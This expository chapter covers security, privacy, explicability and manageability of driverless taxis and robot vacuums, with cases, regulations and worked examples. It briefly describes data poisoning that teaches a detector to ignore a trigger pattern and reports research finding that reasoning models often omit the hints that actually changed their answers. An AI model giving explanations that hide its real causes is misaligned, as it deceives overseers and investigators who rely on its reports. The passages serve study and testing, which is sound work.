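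An attacker also makes test results less reliable. The taxi's perception may fail in only eight of 100,000 encounters because the combination of coat, rain and street lighting that causes the failure is rare. Someone who discovers that combination can recreate it at one crossing every night, so even 37,000 encounters without a miss would be weak evidence of how the taxi will perform there.

The difference is greatest across a fleet. If each of 1,000 taxis has a random computer fault once every 10,000 hours, the company loses one taxi about every ten hours and almost never loses 100 at once. But a flaw in a server they all use can affect the whole fleet in the same minute.

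In 2026, a single security flaw exposed nearly 7,000 DJI robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a video-game controller. He extracted the digital token that proved he owned his vacuum, and DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to the others too. He could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He had used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers, so analysts may now be wrong to rate such an attack as needing rare expertise.

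Azdoufal reported the flaw without exploiting it. DJI told DroneDJ (2026) that an internal review had found the problem in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. The company fixed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) adds that DJI paid $30,000 for one discovery and had patched a separate PIN-code weakness by late February.

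A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and found that it gave access to others, including their cameras, stored maps and wifi passwords. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that in a single day he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test command. The servers checked that a genuine vacuum was connecting (authentication) but not whether it was allowed to control the others (authorisation). He had told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March, Tom's Hardware reports, and it was still open when he published his method. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July.

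Cars have had the same kind of weakness. In November 2024, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into an employee website for Subaru's connected cars. From there they could unlock or start a customer's car and see where it had been for the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

### Sensors, suppliers and training data

An attacker may not need network access to interfere with an autonomous vehicle. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames. The classifier was a research model, and a complete vehicle also has maps, other sensors and software that compares successive frames. The experiment demonstrates a weakness in one component, but it does not show how often a robotaxi would run a stop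 sign.

To guard against this, the taxi should compare sources that an attacker would find hard to deceive at the same time, such as the camera image, the laser measurements, the map and the behaviour of other traffic. It also needs a safe response when these sources disagree, because if it stopped every time, anyone could use a sticker to block a street.

Attackers can also get in through software from suppliers. Topcu and colleagues point out that researchers have found vulnerabilities in the large image-processing libraries that machine-learning systems rely on, and that attackers could use these flaws to change sensor data or run their own code. The taxi company may never have read most of this code, but it has to defend every component because an attacker needs only one weak one.

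A supplier can also leave the update channel open to attackers. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes robot vacuums that had a cryptographic key written into their software and downloaded code without checking its integrity. An attacker could have sent them malicious updates. The flaws affected older software versions, and the agency rated them 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Control of updates also matters for manageability because the company uses the same channel to repair its machines.

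Long before the taxi reaches the road, an attacker who can add or relabel training images may teach its detector to ignore a certain pattern. This is called *data poisoning*. The detector could still score well on ordinary test images because they don't contain the pattern. Engineers can record where each image came from, restrict who may change labels and keep a separate, trusted set for testing. These measures reduce the opportunity for poisoning, but a company that buys a trained model may be unable to check whether its supplier took any of them.

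### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which the regulation was adopted, so the regulation does not bind robotaxi companies there.

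Approval has two parts, which the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) keeps separate in its procedures. The authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for handling attacks, and assesses the vehicle type. Manufacturers usually use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise the engineering behind both, but complying with the standard does not by itself confer approval.

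*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, limits the management certificate to three years. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, manage risks from suppliers and test its own protections. It must keep monitoring vehicles after sale and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, including employees abusing their server access and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor.

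The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle. Because it cannot test everything, it samples, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. If the manufacturer underrates a threat, the authority is less likely to test for it.

Security testers check that the taxi rejects unsigned commands, send malformed messages to its interfaces and try to break in as a criminal would. They prove a weakness if they succeed, but failure shows only that these testers could not get in with the time and tools they had. Testers cannot calculate a yearly attack rate from a month of failed break-ins with a method like the one used for fatal crashes.

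Approval also leaves doubts about a vehicle's security. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a stop sign touches no such component. Its annex does not list altered road signs or poisoned training data, although manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. They must deal with new vulnerabilities within "a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no number of days, so a vehicle can hold a valid approval while a newly discovered flaw remains unfixed.

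### Passengers, bystanders and households

Passengers may not understand what a driverless taxi records, even though they have an account, have accepted the terms and can take another taxi. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that passengers are most likely never told in full how the company will use the data. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, said that a car feels private when no one else is in it. The security expert Bruce Schneier found some supervision reasonable and compared the cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror. That comparison fits live monitoring but not recordings, which others can search a year later.

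Bystanders have not agreed to any terms and can hardly avoid a fleet of self-driving cars that drives down their street all day. The cameras would record them before they could read a notice on the car door. Household robots film people in a more private place. The owner of a robot vacuum may have agreed to its terms, but the owner's children, guests and cleaner probably have not. A floor plan with times of activity can also reveal when a home is empty.

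The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain largely retained in its own law, protects people in all three groups. It usually doesn't cover an owner who looks through a vacuum's camera for purely domestic reasons, but it does cover a manufacturer that handles the recordings. Companies must assess the risks before they systematically monitor public places on a large scale. Companies must also follow several principles that affect the machine's design.

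*Data minimisation* means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. If the taxi drives 50,000 miles a year at an average of 25 miles an hour, each camera records 2,000 hours of video. If the taxi brakes hard once every 100 miles and keeps only the 30 seconds around each event, it stores about four hours per camera, or 0.2% of the total. But if the taxi fails to detect a woman in a dark coat and she jumps clear, the footage that engineers most need is discarded because the taxi did not brake.

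On-device processing can reduce this conflict. Before the taxi deletes its footage, a slower and more accurate detector could search it on board and save only the moments when the two detectors' results differ. Engineers would still lose the cases that both detectors missed, but far fewer than if the taxi deleted the footage of every pedestrian it failed to detect.

*Purpose limitation* means that a taxi company that saves a clip to investigate braking should not later use it to sell advertising. *Storage limitation* means that the company should keep data only for a set period. If it deletes video after a month instead of a year, an intruder who copies the whole archive gets about a twelfth as much. Topcu and colleagues warn that people may later draw inferences from stored data that neither developers nor lawmakers imagined, which is a good reason to delete even data that looks harmless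 today.

### LINDDUN and the weight given to privacy

LINDDUN, a method developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, helps engineers search for privacy threats, as attack lists help them search for security threats. Engineers draw a diagram of the system's data flows and check each point in it against seven categories of threat, whose initials form the method's name.

| Category | Example in the taxi |
|---|---|
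| Linkability | Somebody matches two trips by the same unnamed passenger |
| Identifiability | Somebody works out her name from her home address |
| Non-repudiation | The records leave her unable to deny a visit to a clinic |
| Detectability | An outsider learns that she has an account, without seeing its contents |
| Disclosure of data | An intruder copies the cabin video |
| Unawareness | She does not know that the cabin has microphones |
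| Non-compliance | The company keeps the video longer than its policy allows |

Removing names does little to stop records from being linked. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

Benyahya and colleagues combined LINDDUN with STRIDE, a widely used list of six kinds of security threat, and merged the overlapping categories to get 11. One merged pair, repudiation and non-repudiation, is awkward because the two are opposites. Repudiation is a security threat in which somebody can deny having done something, while non-repudiation is a privacy threat in which they cannot. The taxi company needs undeniable records of what its remote staff told a taxi to do, but it has no similar need to prove which passenger visited a clinic. Keeping the two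 categories separate would make it easier to see that staff and passengers need different rules.

Finding a privacy threat doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Benyahya and colleagues give this formula as the usual way to combine the four impact ratings:

impact = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy,

where negligible counts as 0, moderate as 1, major as 10 and severe as 100. In one of their attack paths, somebody links vehicle data to a person. With a major privacy impact and no other harm, the formula gives 10, which falls in the lowest band, "negligible". A moderate injury also scores 10. They propose a privacy weight that rises with the sensitivity of the data and the ease of linking it to a person, and falls if protective technology is in place. With this weight, the same attack path rates as moderate. The change corrects an obvious bias, although somebody still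 has to choose and defend the new weights.

Auditors can also derive tests from the LINDDUN categories. An auditor can have an actor take a ride, wait until the retention period ends and then search the servers, backups and suppliers' copies for video of the ride. A hired team can test identifiability by trying to name volunteers from blurred or pseudonymous records. The auditor can compare the data that leaves the car with the company's privacy notice. A pass is provisional because somebody may later combine the records with a new outside source.

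Regulation 155 adds little assurance about privacy because it leaves privacy to national and regional law. It requires security monitoring to respect the privacy rights of "car owners or drivers", a phrase that leaves out taxi passengers and pedestrians.

### Vehicle credentials that change

Some cars broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second to warn nearby vehicles. Each message carries a digital signature so that receivers can check that it comes from a genuine car. If a car always used the same signature, anyone with a row of roadside receivers could follow it all day. Cars therefore switch between short-lived certificates that contain no name, called *pseudonymous credentials*. In the American design, the Security Credential Management System, a car has about 20 certificates for each week. Separate organisations each hold part of the information needed to trace a certificate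 to a vehicle, so that none can do it alone.

Switching certificates does not hide a car from a receiver that picks up its messages continuously. At 30 miles an hour the taxi travels 1.3 metres between messages, so an observer who sees one certificate disappear and another appear just over a metre further on can guess that both belong to the same car. Switching works better when the car is out of the receiver's range or when several nearby cars switch together. It does not protect passengers from the taxi company, which knows where its cars are.

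The certificates also create a security risk. A thief who extracts 20 valid ones could imitate 20 cars and fake a traffic jam. This kind of impersonation is known as a *Sybil attack*. Regulation 155 lists this threat and requires cryptographic keys to be stored securely to protect against it. Giving each car fewer certificates would limit the fake traffic but make real cars easier to track.

### When the police want the footage

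A thief rode to a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo, took an armful of men's shorts and left in the same car. In April 2026 police served a warrant on Waymo for the account details and video. According to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), which draws on the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the company had already deleted the cabin footage, and the exterior video showed only blurred faces. The account details did not lead to the thief either, and by June the police still had no suspect. A police sergeant quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* said criminals often order services with stolen information or a burner phone.

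Deletion and blurring worked as privacy measures in this case, to the studio's disadvantage. They also protected every innocent passenger and passer-by whom Waymo's cars had filmed. But the Miami Herald notes that Waymo doesn't say how long it keeps footage, so passengers cannot know what a warrant would produce, and outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps to a limit.

Neuman describes a 2025 hit-and-run inquiry in Los Angeles in which police used video from a Waymo with a clear view of the crime, which led critics to call the cars a mobile surveillance platform. In Phoenix, however, The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars go unsolved and that officers have repeatedly asked for video that never arrived. Waymo generally requires a warrant or court order for footage.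 Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company also reviews the scope of each request, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

A warrant requirement limits what the police can demand, but a company can still contact them voluntarily. Waymo did so in San Mateo, California, in July 2026, after its systems detected two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from one of its cars. Waymo disabled the car, and officers who had heard reports of a firearm carried out a high-risk stop. They released the teenagers to their parents, and any charges would depend on the cabin video. Calling the police about an apparent gun is easy to defend, but passengers have little idea which behaviour triggers a call, and a false alarm could bring armed officers to the car.

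### Encryption, deletion and local processing

Companies often reassure customers that they encrypt data, delete it or process it on the device. Each measure protects against only some of these threats.

| Threat | Encryption | Deletion | Local processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or dazzled camera | No help | No help | No help |
| Eavesdropper on an upload | Strong protection | No help during the upload | Strong, if nothing leaves the machine |
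| Server that shows data to the wrong customer | No help if the server can decrypt it | Protects old recordings, not live video | Strong, if the machine cannot stream |
| Police warrant | No help if the company holds the key | Strong after the deletion date | Partial, since police can seize the machine |
| New use by the company | No help | Limits how much it can reuse | Strong for data that stays on the machine |
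| Tracking by signed broadcasts | No help, since nearby cars must read them | No help | No help |

Encryption hides a message's contents, but the taxi must also verify who sent it. Regulation 155 therefore requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages they receive. Such checks would not have stopped the vacuum attacks, in which the servers accepted a genuine token or certificate but gave its holder excessive permissions. The fix was to check permissions for each device.

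Deleting data can destroy evidence of attacks and crashes. Regulation 155 requires data that helps investigators analyse attempted and successful attacks, and event recorders must preserve data from the moments before a crash. The company can store these records separately, limit access to a few people, and still delete routine cabin video quickly. It should publish how long it keeps the records and the video.

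Local processing gives the broadest privacy protection, but it makes the vehicle the target for anyone seeking the data. American police sometimes obtain warrants to tow vehicles that may hold video, according to the *Chronicle* extracts on Slashdot. A taxi that stores a month of footage is also more attractive to thieves than one that stores an hour.

A well-designed household robot would keep its maps on the machine and encrypt any live video with a key stored only on the owner's phone. A server flaw like DJI's would then expose unreadable data. Encryption would not stop the owner, who holds the key, from using the robot to watch a partner or a guest. If the robot had a light or sound that the owner could not switch off, others in the room would at least know that the camera was on.

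## Explicability: making behaviour understandable and reconstructable

An investigator who wants to know why a driverless taxi braked late for a woman in a dark coat may need video that privacy rules encourage the company to delete. The investigation depends on the taxi's *explicability*, but researchers use that word in several senses, and a machine can be explicable in one but not another.

### Three uses of the word

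In AI ethics, the term "explicability" comes from Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who proposed five principles in *AI4People* (2018). They took four from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). A taxi company that publishes every detail of its pedestrian detector meets the requirement for intelligibility but not accountability if nobody can establish who was responsible for testing the detector in the dark.

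Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University calls a robot's behaviour explicable when it matches what an observer expects. For example, an autonomous taxi that signals and pulls in gently needs no explanation, because observers expect it to do so.

Operators and investigators, however, usually use "explicability" to mean information about why a machine took a particular action. Suppose the taxi waits at a green light for a cyclist the passenger cannot see behind a bus. The wait is inexplicable to the passenger in Kambhampati's sense, but an engineer could explain it from the logs within minutes. Conversely, a taxi that passes a row of parked vans at the speed limit does what many passengers expect, and nobody asks for an explanation until somebody steps into the road.

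### Measuring the distance from expected behaviour

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, turned the idea of expected behaviour into a formula. They give the example of an automated car that changes lanes with sharp, precise movements. The manoeuvre may be the best one for a car with such good sensors and steering, but it looks reckless to a passenger who assumes that the car has human abilities. An explicable plan π reaches the goal while minimising

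cost(π) + distance(π, expected plan).

The observer may expect any of several plans. *Explicable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), from the same line of research, assumes that these are the plans that would be optimal if the observer's beliefs about the robot were true. It then measures the distance from the robot's plan to the nearest of them.

The simplest distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

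distance = 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan).

Suppose a passenger expects the taxi to signal, slow early, pull in and stop. The figures below are invented and combine time and energy in one unit.

| Taxi's plan | Cost | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in, stop | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Signal, pull in, stop | 1.1 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Signal, slow early, pull in, stop | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |

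The taxi should signal but not slow early. If the designers give distance double weight, the totals become 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5, and the taxi should do everything the passenger expects. The original definition gives no weights, so the result depends on the units used to measure cost.

This distance also does not depend on the order of the actions. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns into a parking space, parks and then switches on its indicator. If a driver behind expected the same three actions with the indicator first, the distance is zero. The researchers therefore also compare the state of the car after each action. After one action, the expected car is on the road and signalling, while the real one has turned without a signal, so the two states have nothing in common and differ by 1. They differ by 1 again after the second action and by 0 after the third, for an average of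 about 0.67. Another measure compares how each action makes the next one possible.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested how well these distances match human judgement by asking people to label each action in a plan as explicable or not, then fitting a statistical model to the scores. In the parking example, the turn and the parking are explicable but the late signal is not, so the score falls from 100% after two actions to 67% after three. Because scores can rise and fall in this way, a planner has to keep searching up to a cost limit instead of stopping at the first good plan it finds.

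The observer's beliefs may be wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues treat them only as a guide, since people may expect plans that the robot cannot carry out or that are far too inefficient. People may also expect dangerous plans. If the safety case limits the taxi to 15 miles an hour beside parked vans and the passenger expects 30, the taxi should keep to the limit even though this will surprise the passenger. A short message could then correct the passenger's beliefs. Kambhampati's group calls this *model reconciliation*. The cyclist behind the taxi will not see the message and may have different expectations.

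### Who needs an explanation, and when

| Person | Question | When the answer is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Will the taxi stop for me? | Within about a second |
| Passenger | Why have we stopped? | During the ride |
| Engineer | What failed, and where else would it fail? | Before the next software release |
| Accident investigator | What happened, and what would have prevented it? | Over the following months |
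| Court | Who should have prevented it? | Perhaps years later |

A pedestrian learns more from seeing a driverless taxi slow down than from a message on its bonnet. "Waiting for a cyclist" may be enough explanation for the passenger, but an engineer needs to know when the software first detected the cyclist and how certain the detection was. A court may need both that information and the maintenance contract.

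IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering body IEEE, similarly sets separate transparency requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A robot can therefore be at level 4 for users and level 0 for investigators.

The levels for users show how the scale works. The tests in the table are examples for a hospital delivery robot.

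| Level | What users get | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents with general principles and example situations | Nurses read them, then predict what the robot will do at a blocked door |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Nurses rehearse the same situation in a simulator |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | An assessor blocks the corridor and asks why the robot stopped |
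| 4 | An answer about what the robot would do in a given situation | An assessor asks about a fire alarm, then sounds one |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user | A nurse and a technician compare what they receive during one delivery |

An assessor can quickly check whether a robot has an explanation button, but needs an experiment to find out whether the explanations are true. In a 2021 paper, roboticist Alan Winfield, who helped to write the standard, and his colleagues described transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action. Assessors should therefore create the cause themselves, for example by draining the battery or covering a sensor, and compare it with the robot's answer. They also need a balanced set of causes, because if 46 of 50 staged stops involve an obstacle, a robot that always answers "obstacle ahead" will be right 92% of the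 time.

### The recorder in the new UN rules

After a serious crash, an investigator may have nobody to question. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which defines a common record format, notes that the driving system could hold the only direct record of what happened.

UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems, requires vehicles to carry a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

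According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder logs when the automated system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or begins a fallback response. It also saves continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors around a trigger such as a collision. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, adds severe failures, braking, lights and signals to the list of what is worth logging.

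An investigator can use these data to narrow down the cause of a crash. If the woman in the dark coat appears in the images but not among the objects the software detected, perception failed. If the software detected her but did not command braking, the fault lies in the decision software. If it commanded braking and the taxi barely slowed, the investigator should examine the brakes or the road surface.

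Images were among the last details negotiators settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to make them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In May the responsible working party amended Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the amendment to the Technical Regulation includes the word "Mandatory" and the seven-second window. Its summary for Regulation 185 lists the same word and the removal of the square brackets that marked unsettled text, but no new interval. The window, which applies specifically to images, therefore seems to remain in both.

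At 30 miles an hour, a taxi travels about 94 metres in seven seconds, so the images should show the parked van well before the woman steps out. The recording period after the crash may be too short. If a taxi hits someone, stops, and then drags them while pulling over ten seconds later, the recording will miss the dragging unless it triggers another recording.

Under draft UNECE guidance, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the company stores them in the vehicle or elsewhere. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display should also show when the automated system was on or off, with access to exact times limited to protect privacy.

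Whether a recorder saves data from a crash depends on its trigger. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two industry associations object that the triggers in existing lorry recorders, such as sudden deceleration, do not reliably indicate a crash. A lorry may brake hard many times without hitting anything, and may hardly slow when it hits a cyclist. The associations prefer a trigger based on a detected collision, perhaps with another linked to the airbags and seat belts. But a vehicle that fails to detect contact with a pedestrian could then also fail to save the evidence.

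Near misses are another gap. The working group on recorders left them to a second phase, and in its March 2026 notes on GlobalAutoRegs it called for clearer concepts and a better explanation of how near-miss data would improve safety. For now, a near miss in which the taxi never brakes may leave no detailed record.

Ordinary cars already carry event data recorders, which mainly record a car's speed and the severity of the impact. UN Regulation No. 160, as published by the European Union, excludes the location, date and time of the crash and any information about the driver. In March 2026 the working group chose ten readings a second rather than two for the next version, despite industry objections to the burden. At 30 miles an hour, the car would be recorded every 1.3 metres instead of every 6.7. The group has postponed a decision on whether automated vehicles also need this recorder, because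 it overlaps with the DSSAD.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a broader recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They wanted every robot and autonomous system to carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. "Ethical" refers to its purpose of helping people find out how a robot caused an accident and who was responsible.

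A continuous record would include near misses, which a collision trigger does not capture. It would also suit machines that can do harm without any impact. If a care robot fails to remind someone to take their medicine, there is no sudden deceleration to trigger a recording, and the family may notice only days later. But a care robot that records continuously would capture everything that happens in a person's home, revealing much more than a car recorder that keeps 14 seconds of images.

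Winfield and Jirotka's proposal works best when a robot has internal states that people can read. A conventional planner might store "route A blocked, route B chosen", which is close to an explanation. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such entry to store, so an investigator can save millions of its internal values and still not know why the robot turned left.

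### Models that put their reasons into words

Some newer models generate text that looks like the missing entry. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia driving model that produces a short causal account of the scene and then plans a path. Nvidia released an open model from this family in January 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) similarly generates reasoning in words between a robot's actions.

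The Nvidia researchers reported that a further stage of training made the text and the planned path 37% more consistent. They are consistent if, for example, the path slows when the text contains "slow for the pedestrian". This is useful, but the pedestrian may still not be the reason the path slows. The model might slow down at every crossing, whether or not anyone is there, and generate a plausible reason each time.

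Engineers can test whether the model's written explanation names the real cause by changing the scene. In an invented example, the taxi slows in 96 of 100 simulated runs with a pedestrian at the crossing and in 91 of 100 without one. The pedestrian makes a difference in only about five runs in 100, so an explanation that names her as the reason is usually misleading. Engineers can also keep the scene the same and change the explanation, for example to "crossing clear". If the path stays the same, the model does not use the explanation to choose it. An explanation can fail this second test and still name the right cause, just as a passenger who has no control of the car can correctly explain why the driver braked.

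In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Xurui Song and colleagues trained driving models to generate reasoning before a plan, then removed one source of information at a time. The plans became much worse without the data on the car's own motion and its route, but hardly changed without the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and did not determine the plan.

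Results from experiments with robots are more mixed. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), William Chen and colleagues found that robots trained to generate reasoning kept much of the benefit even when they skipped the reasoning during a task. Learning to produce the text had apparently improved the model's internal representation of the scene. But generating it during the task could still improve the robot's choice of actions.

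Language models can also leave out the real cause of their answers when they explain their reasoning. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and neither was driving a car, so the percentages don't carry over to a taxi, but engineers could use the same method. They could train a driving model in a simulator where a certain billboard stands near every hazard, then show it the billboard on an empty road. If the taxi brakes and its explanation cites a pedestrian, the engineers know the explanation is false.

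A recorder should probably keep such text, because it takes little storage space and may point to a cause that the investigator can test. But the investigator should treat it as another output of the model. Developers also need to repeat the tests with each release.

### Whether tested behaviour is enough

Some philosophers doubt that people need explanations from a machine that works well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. By the same reasoning, a record of far fewer injuries over hundreds of millions of miles is a better reason to trust a driverless taxi than a clear account of its neural network. Choosing a more explainable network would lead to more deaths if it missed more pedestrians.

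In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins objects to explicability as a general requirement for AI. In his view, the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the kind of machine that makes it. A person refused a bank loan is entitled to reasons, for example, but nobody needs an explanation of each small steering correction.

This is a strong case against demanding an explanation for everything a taxi does, but it is weaker after a crash, because engineers cannot tell from a good average what to repair. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found from the car's data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different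 moments. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. It also delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Engineers can correct faults like these once they have found them in a record.

The investigators needed a record of what the machine detected and when, and people who understood the software. They did not need the machine to be able to describe its reasons. Seven seconds of images would have covered the moment of first detection in Tempe, but not shown how the classifications changed.

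Engineers can replay the recorded scene through the neural network and change one thing at a time, such as the woman's coat or the wet road, until the network detects her. They may then know enough to choose new training data, even if nobody can explain the network's inner workings. Replaying the scene requires the company to keep the exact software version and good enough sensor data.

An accident can have causes outside the software. The Safety Board found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising operators poorly. Investigators had to look for those causes in the company's procedures and staff management.

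## Manageability: stopping, assisting and updating machines in service

After investigators work out why one taxi failed to detect a pedestrian, every other taxi with the same software may still have the fault. The company may then have to slow the fleet down, keep it off unlit streets, replace the software or bring the cars in. How well it can do these things depends on the fleet's *manageability*.

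### Manageability and its neighbours

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines manageability more vaguely in its *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a vocabulary for machines that combine computing with physical parts. Its definition, concerns about managing the system's function, is nearly circular. Two other entries are more useful to a taxi company. *Monitorability* is how easily and reliably authorised people can stay aware of a system's state. *Controllability* is mainly the system's ability to control something physical, such as the taxi's speed, although the entry also mentions the ability to modify the system itself.

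*Human oversight*, a term in the European Union's AI Act, concerns whether the people supervising a system in use can understand, override and stop it. *Maintainability* usually means how easily technicians can keep a machine in working order. A taxi with good diagnostics and sensors that unclip in a minute is maintainable, but a fleet of them is still hard to manage if 200 stop at once and nobody answers the phone.

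Manageability consists of six functions, and each one suggests a test.

| Function | In the taxi fleet | What an assessor could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Staff see each taxi's position, condition and software version | Time until staff notice ten stationary taxis in one district |
| Stop | Staff order a taxi to pull over or stay still | Whether taxis stop safely when the mobile network fails |
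| Assist | A remote worker answers a taxi's request for advice | Waiting time at the busiest hour |
| Restrict | Staff close a street to the fleet or lower its top speed | Number of taxis that enter the street after the order |
| Update | Engineers install new software | Time needed to reverse a bad release |
| Withdraw | The company takes the fleet off the road | Time until the last taxi has left |

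### From a blocked lane to the depot

Suppose the taxi comes up behind a lorry that is unloading in its lane, and a man on the kerb is waving. The software cannot classify the gesture with enough confidence, so the taxi slows down and sends its camera images to a control room. A worker there selects "pass on the left". The taxi checks that the way is clear and drives round the lorry.

If the taxi gets no answer, or if a sensor has failed, it enters a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state for when it cannot continue safely. It may stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb. Pulling over keeps the road clear, but the taxi must drive further with a possible fault. Staff then try to restart it remotely. If that fails, a field crew drives or tows it to the depot.

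A British paper of September 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists other reasons for such a stop, including collisions, a remote order and a person's failure to take over when asked. It calls the resulting state a "mitigated risk condition", which is a better name because stopping does not always minimise risk. It leaves open the definition and the operator's obligations after the stop.

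### Remote assistance, remote driving and handovers

A remote assistant gives a machine advice or permission while the machine still controls itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes. Waymo's remote assistants can indicate the safest action but do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes remote assistance systems in which the worker chooses or draws a path for the vehicle to follow.

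Delay is much more dangerous when a person drives a taxi remotely than when they only advise it. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a taxi at 30 miles an hour travels 4 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. A taxi that only receives advice can still brake by itself if someone steps into the road. Remote driving also needs many more people. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated road freight with 125 remote drivers in place of 250 truck drivers. The remote drivers could switch to another truck while the first waited between trips, but each moving truck still needed a driver's full attention.

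A remote worker also starts with a poor picture of the situation, because they have not watched it develop and cannot feel the vehicle move. The best evidence on how long people need to take over comes from drivers inside simulated cars. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner but generally less well than those given seven. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers travelling at 70 miles an hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A remote driver who joins in the middle of a problem may well need longer, although these experiments did not test that.

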